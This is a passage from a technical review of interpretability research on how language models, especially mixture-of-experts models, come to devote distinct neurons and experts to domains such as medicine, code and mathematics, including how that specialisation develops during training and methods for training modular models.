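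The actual overlaps exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the overlap was 66%, compared with an expected 38%. The halves therefore share important neurons inside the experts, as well as the experts themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much different groups would overlap if the neurons in each expert kept the same ranking for every kind of text. The overlap would then be 29% to 49%, well above the actual 15% to 24%, so even when two groups use the same expert, they tend to use different neurons in it.

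### Format and content

Format seems to matter a great deal, since free-text and multiple-choice samples with the same general content share only 35% of their neurons (averaged over the six models and four cutoffs from 1% to 12.5%). But some of this apparent effect may come from differences in the questions. For example, the free-text mathematics comes from collections of mathematics problems, while the multiple-choice version includes general science questions.

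Content still seems to matter more than format. When the format is the same but the content differs, Zhou and colleagues' figures average about 15% for free text and 21% for multiple choice, both well below 35%.

The strongest evidence that topic influences which neurons groups share comes from medicine. In five of the six models, the free-text and multiple-choice medical groups share more neurons than any other pair, between 41% and 52% at the 6.25% cutoff. Unlike the overlap between the two Chinese groups, this overlap can't come from a language that the other groups lack, although the medical groups do share medical vocabulary.

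### Where each domain's neurons are

To compare neurons with routing, Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were selected for just one of the nine groups. They asked whether a domain had more of these exclusive neurons in an expert than its overall share would predict:

enrichment = domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons / domain's share of the layer's exclusive neurons

For example, suppose 200 of a layer's 1,000 exclusive neurons belong to medicine. An expert with 50 exclusive neurons, 25 of them medical, has an enrichment of 50%/20%, or 2.5. Another expert with 150 exclusive neurons, 30 of them medical, has an enrichment of only 1, even though it contains more medical neurons. An expert counts as enriched if its enrichment is above 1 by a statistically significant margin.

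On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and those experts held 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. With nine groups, the average expert was enriched for about one to two of them. Experts therefore mix neurons from different groups, but in very uneven proportions.

Enrichment also predicted routing on new texts, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the models. Part of this relationship comes from the method, because a neuron can score only on tokens that its expert receives. After the team adjusted the scores for the number of tokens each expert received, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

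### Topic or tokens

Code and Chinese differ from the other groups in their tokens as well as their topics, and Armstrong and colleagues found such domains much easier to separate than school subjects. Of the 36 pairs of groups that Zhou and colleagues compare, 21 include at least one of the three groups with code or Chinese. The average overlap between groups may therefore understate how many neurons medicine and mathematics share.

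Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by counting only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that appear in both halves of all nine groups, which made up 9% to 16% of the text. The overlap between different groups rose in every model, so differences in vocabulary explain some of the separation. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size.

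This rules out the current token as the full explanation, but not the surrounding tokens. Attention lets the hidden state at a comma carry information from the preceding words, so a comma in a Chinese text can activate different neurons from one in an English text even when the topic is the same. Comparing only English medical and English mathematical texts in the same format would be a better test, and these groups would also share many more tokens.

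The models depend on the selected neurons. When Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for code to zero, every model scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. Removing the top 10% for mathematics, in either format, left scores of about 1% or less on the word problems in GSM8K. Removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any of the nine tests.

Results for medicine were less dramatic. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, fell by 5 to 38 points in five models. In Qwen1.5-MoE it rose from 15% to as much as 46%, because the original model had answered "maybe" to almost every question and the damaged model mostly stopped doing so.

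These experiments don't establish that the sets of neurons are modules, because the team tested each set only on its own domain and didn't exclude neurons that other domains also use.

### Whether this settles the dispute

Zhou and colleagues propose that each domain's neurons are spread over experts that also serve other domains. The number of tokens each expert receives can therefore vary little by topic, even if different topics activate different neurons inside the experts.

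Qwen1.5-MoE fits this explanation best. Its enriched experts received only 3.7 percentage points more of the routing for their own group than for other groups, compared with 13.5 to 26 points in the other five models. Yet its neuron sets overlapped by 58% within a group and only 15% between groups. Its experts, like Mixtral's, were probably harder to specialise because its developers built it from an ordinary model.

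The other five models show clear routing preferences, so there is less to reconcile. The explanation may account for Mixtral, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it. If their method found distinct neuron sets for English-language medicine and mathematics in Mixtral, the lack of a pattern in its routing would no longer be evidence against specialisation by subject. If the sets were nearly the same, Mixtral would be less specialised than newer models.

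## How specialisation develops during training

Most of the experiments so far examined fully trained models. To find out when neurons specialise, researchers repeat the same measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They also need an untrained copy with random weights, because some apparent specialisation exists before training starts.

### Topic patterns in an untrained model

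Pochinkov and colleagues selected the neurons in Mistral 7B that were most specific to each of their text collections, then did the same in a version of the model with random weights. Pairs of collections that shared many of these neurons in the trained model also tended to share many in the random one.

An untrained network can still respond to vocabulary. Suppose a neuron's random weights happen to make it activate strongly on "patient", a word that is common in medical abstracts and full medical papers but rare in court opinions. The neuron will then be among the most specific for both medical collections, so they will seem to share a medical neuron.

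Training lowered most of the overlaps, but those between similar collections, such as the two medical ones, stayed the same or rose. Pochinkov and colleagues take the resemblance between the random and trained models as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains useful parts that training picks out. But they generated new random weights for the comparison, so no neuron in their random model could have developed into one in Mistral 7B. Shared vocabulary is a simpler explanation for the resemblance.

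Other results from untrained networks fit this. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% of neurons for different abilities overlapped by only about 1% in random models, as expected by chance. Most of the abilities they tested involve different words, so random neurons probably had little shared vocabulary to respond to. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three untrained models for readable features and found almost none. Its detection scores were still 0.60 to 0.68, above the chance level of 0.5, which it attributes to similar token vectors staying similar after random weights transform them.

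Overlap studies therefore need an untrained copy of the model as a baseline, as well as random sets of neurons. If two medical collections share 20% of their selected neurons in a trained model and 15% in an untrained copy, training may have added only 5 percentage points, even if random sets would share just 1%. Studies of selective neurons and groups of neurons need the same baseline. It's harder to apply to attribution scores, because an untrained model doesn't answer questions correctly.

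Labels for what a unit responds to also need to be compared with those from a randomised model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) scored how well automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features predicted the features' activity. Trained and randomised models had fairly similar scores, so a good score doesn't show that a model learned the feature.

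### Groups settle before single neurons

Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch, a T5 and a Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts. At each checkpoint they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well their activations identified a given ability. They also ranked groups of neurons by the average score of their members. The groups were the experts in the Switch Transformer and sets of neurons with similar incoming weights in T5. They then compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints using rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

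The groups reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training, and the neurons after about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model first forms a coarse modular structure, and that individual neurons take on their specific functions later.

Averaging over many neurons could make any group look stable, but random groups settled later than the real ones, so averaging isn't the whole explanation. The team formed the T5 groups from the last checkpoint and applied them to all the earlier ones, so it could not have seen groups that formed early and later broke up. The Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its experts are fixed from the start. It showed the same order of events, although its structure fluctuated more early on.

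### Neurons keep changing their importance

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in larger models with experts. They used 34 checkpoints from OLMoE's main pre-training run, covering 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens, and seven from OpenMoE. For each domain and layer, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the layer's output, and experts by the sum of their neurons' contributions. They also studied OLMoE and a third model, Instella, during post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

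The table gives rank correlations. Those between the first and last checkpoints are means, and the rest are medians.

| Checkpoints compared | Model | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in pre-training | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Neighbours in pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| First and last in pre-training | OLMoE | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| First and last in pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.450 | 0.526 |
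| Neighbours in post-training | OLMoE | 0.9969 | 0.9981 |
| Neighbours in post-training | Instella | 0.9975 | 0.9989 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the experts look stable while the neurons keep changing places. Changes in routing don't fully explain this. In 240 OLMoE comparisons, the neuron correlation was below 0.90 even though at most 5% of the routing had shifted between experts. On new texts, 209 of these comparisons still met both conditions.

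Over the whole run, however, the experts also change a great deal. The correlation between their rankings at OLMoE's first and last checkpoints is 0.433, not far above the neurons' 0.337. If each of the 33 steps had changed the ranking independently by the median amount, the correlation would be about 0.7, so either some steps changed it much more than the median or small changes built up in one direction. Zhang and colleagues' 15% doesn't rule out a large change over the whole run either, because a ranking that barely changes between checkpoints can still drift a long way.

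The separation between domains hardly changed in OLMoE, even though the neurons that matter most for domains such as medicine or code kept changing. After 20 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the main run, two samples from the same domain shared 70.5% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 20.8%. The gap between these figures stayed between 48 and 51.5 percentage points until the end of post-training.

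A gap this large so early in training could come mainly from vocabulary, especially since the domains include Chinese and code. Zhou and colleagues had no untrained checkpoint, so they couldn't measure the gap before training began.

### Why post-training seems to change so little

The post-training medians combine three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers. Its neuron correlation was 0.972 in OLMoE but only 0.853 in Instella, which is close to the median for OpenMoE's pre-training steps. The two later steps, which include training on preferences between answers, changed almost nothing, with correlations above 0.997.

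The post-training steps may look stable partly because they change the weights less than pre-training does. Neighbouring OLMoE pre-training checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. Post-training usually uses far less text and a smaller learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

A late phase of OLMoE's pre-training suggests that neuron rankings change less when the learning rate is low. Developers typically lower the learning rate towards zero in such a phase. The rankings at the start and end of an 80-billion-token interval had a correlation of 0.986, compared with an average of 0.933 between neighbouring checkpoints in the main run, which were about twice as far apart. Ordinary pre-training can therefore also leave the rankings nearly unchanged.

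But the amount of training can't fully explain how much the neurons are reordered. In Instella, supervised fine-tuning reordered them more than either of the two preceding pre-training stages, so the kind of text probably matters too. A fair control would continue training the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate as in preference training. If the neurons moved just as little, their stability could not be attributed to preference training in particular.

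### When the layers take on different roles

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* maps eight snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, taken between 1 billion and 3,896 billion training tokens. Specialisation for languages appears first. By 51 billion tokens, the middle layers have a band of neurons for patterns of relations, with a band for topics beside it. Both bands sharpen until 500 billion tokens, about 13% of the run, and then stop changing.

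That is close to the 15% at which Zhang and colleagues' groups settled, but the two studies measured different things. Nordfors scales each snapshot's map to its own strongest neurons, so the maps can't show whether topic neurons became stronger overall. Nordfors also doesn't map the untrained model. And a band can stay in the same layers while its neurons change, as we would expect from Zhou and colleagues' results.

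Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, describe in more detail how models come to represent language and meaning separately. They studied checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and trained a classifier to identify a text's language from the hidden state of one token. In the 560-million-parameter model, the classifier did well at every layer early in training. By the end of training, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer, and the middle layers also held less information about the language, but the last layers still identified it well.

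They also looked for the 500 neurons that best detected each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", in each language. In the untrained model, these neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where repeated words are the only clue to the concept. Later in training, many were in the middle layers, and two languages shared about a sixth of them on average. The non-English sentences were machine translations of the English ones, so recurring names and numbers may account for some of the sharing, but they can't easily explain why the sharing grew during training, since the sentences stayed the same.

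An intervention suggests that the shared neurons affect what the model generates. Riemenschneider and Frank set the "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text to their typical values and let the model generate text. At step 10,000, it generated Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes, but in English.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar shift away from surface form between checkpoints at 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Features important for grammar in early checkpoints detect things like the ending "-ists", while later ones detect names and technical nouns. Some simple features, such as one for line breaks, persist throughout.

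### Training a model to be modular

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce parts that are separate in their connections. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into clusters and measure

clusterability = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

With two equal clusters, random weights would score 0.5. The best division found in an ordinary image classifier scored only 0.6, and the reported results for a small language model are similar.

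They then trained models to be more clusterable by penalising weights that connect different clusters. The clusters were arbitrary blocks of equal size, so any specialisation had to develop during training. In an image classifier, one cluster became necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. In GPT-2 Small, which the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with four clusters, one or two clusters were enough for most predictions, whereas many predictions needed three or four without the penalty.

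Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance in the models they tested. However, how far they could separate a layer of GPT-2 before performance dropped varied between layers. They also show mathematically that a modular layer can represent fewer functions, so modularity may reduce performance more on harder tasks. They didn't test whether GPT-2's clusters differed by topic.

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) uses labelled text to build modules for particular domains. The method divides a model's weights into small groups and checks how each domain's text would change them. If the domains would change a group in similar directions, the group goes mostly to a shared module. If one domain would change it much more than the others, and in a different direction, the group goes mostly to that domain's module and learns mainly from that domain's text.

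The experiments covered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, trained on six domains including biomedicine, law, code and mathematics, and a much smaller model trained on six artificial tasks. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, when a module was removed. The control used the same training but with random, fixed assignments.

| Model | Own domain | Other domains | Own domain, random assignment | Other domains, random assignment |
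|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The damage is selective but small. It lowers the typical probability of the right token by only 14% to 17%, whereas silencing the language neurons in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment lowered it by at least 83%. A model without its legal module would still predict legal text well. The domains also come from different collections, such as court cases and research abstracts, so the modules may reflect style as well as subject.

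On average, the modular models predicted text better than the same models did after ordinary training on the same data. Models whose weights were assigned to domains at random did much worse, with a loss 0.19 nats higher in Qwen3-8B, so it matters which weights each domain has to itself. Without the shared module, the small model made more mistakes, and its other modules became less selective.

Two other projects build separation into pre-training. In *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, the router picks a subset of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that subset. A document usually stays within one domain, so groups of experts can specialise without labels. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts four optional capabilities into separate sets of parameters, which a developer can remove from a single model.

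### What this means for the explanations of specialisation

The early results support Armstrong and colleagues' idea that separate tokens produce separate neurons. Differences in vocabulary affect a network before it has learned anything, and OLMoE's domains were distinct by its first checkpoint. But different tokens don't keep neurons separate as training continues. BLOOM increasingly used the same neurons for the same concept in Spanish and Chinese, even though the two languages share few tokens. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that a model with limited capacity saves space by sharing neurons between languages.

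None of these studies directly tests whether specialisation develops to prevent interference. Interference between domains during normal training would explain the gains in *CORTEX*, but they could have other causes. A better test would apply Meng and colleagues' measure of conflicting weight changes to an ordinary model and compare the conflicts with the separation that develops.

None of the studies follows English exam questions in a single format through training, so they also leave open when a model starts to process school subjects differently. OLMo-2-7B's training snapshots are public, so researchers could measure how selectively neurons respond to law and biology in each snapshot and in an untrained copy. If this selectivity barely rose above the untrained level, vocabulary would be enough to explain it, but if it rose as the model learned to answer the questions, it would more likely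 reflect something the model had learned about the subjects.
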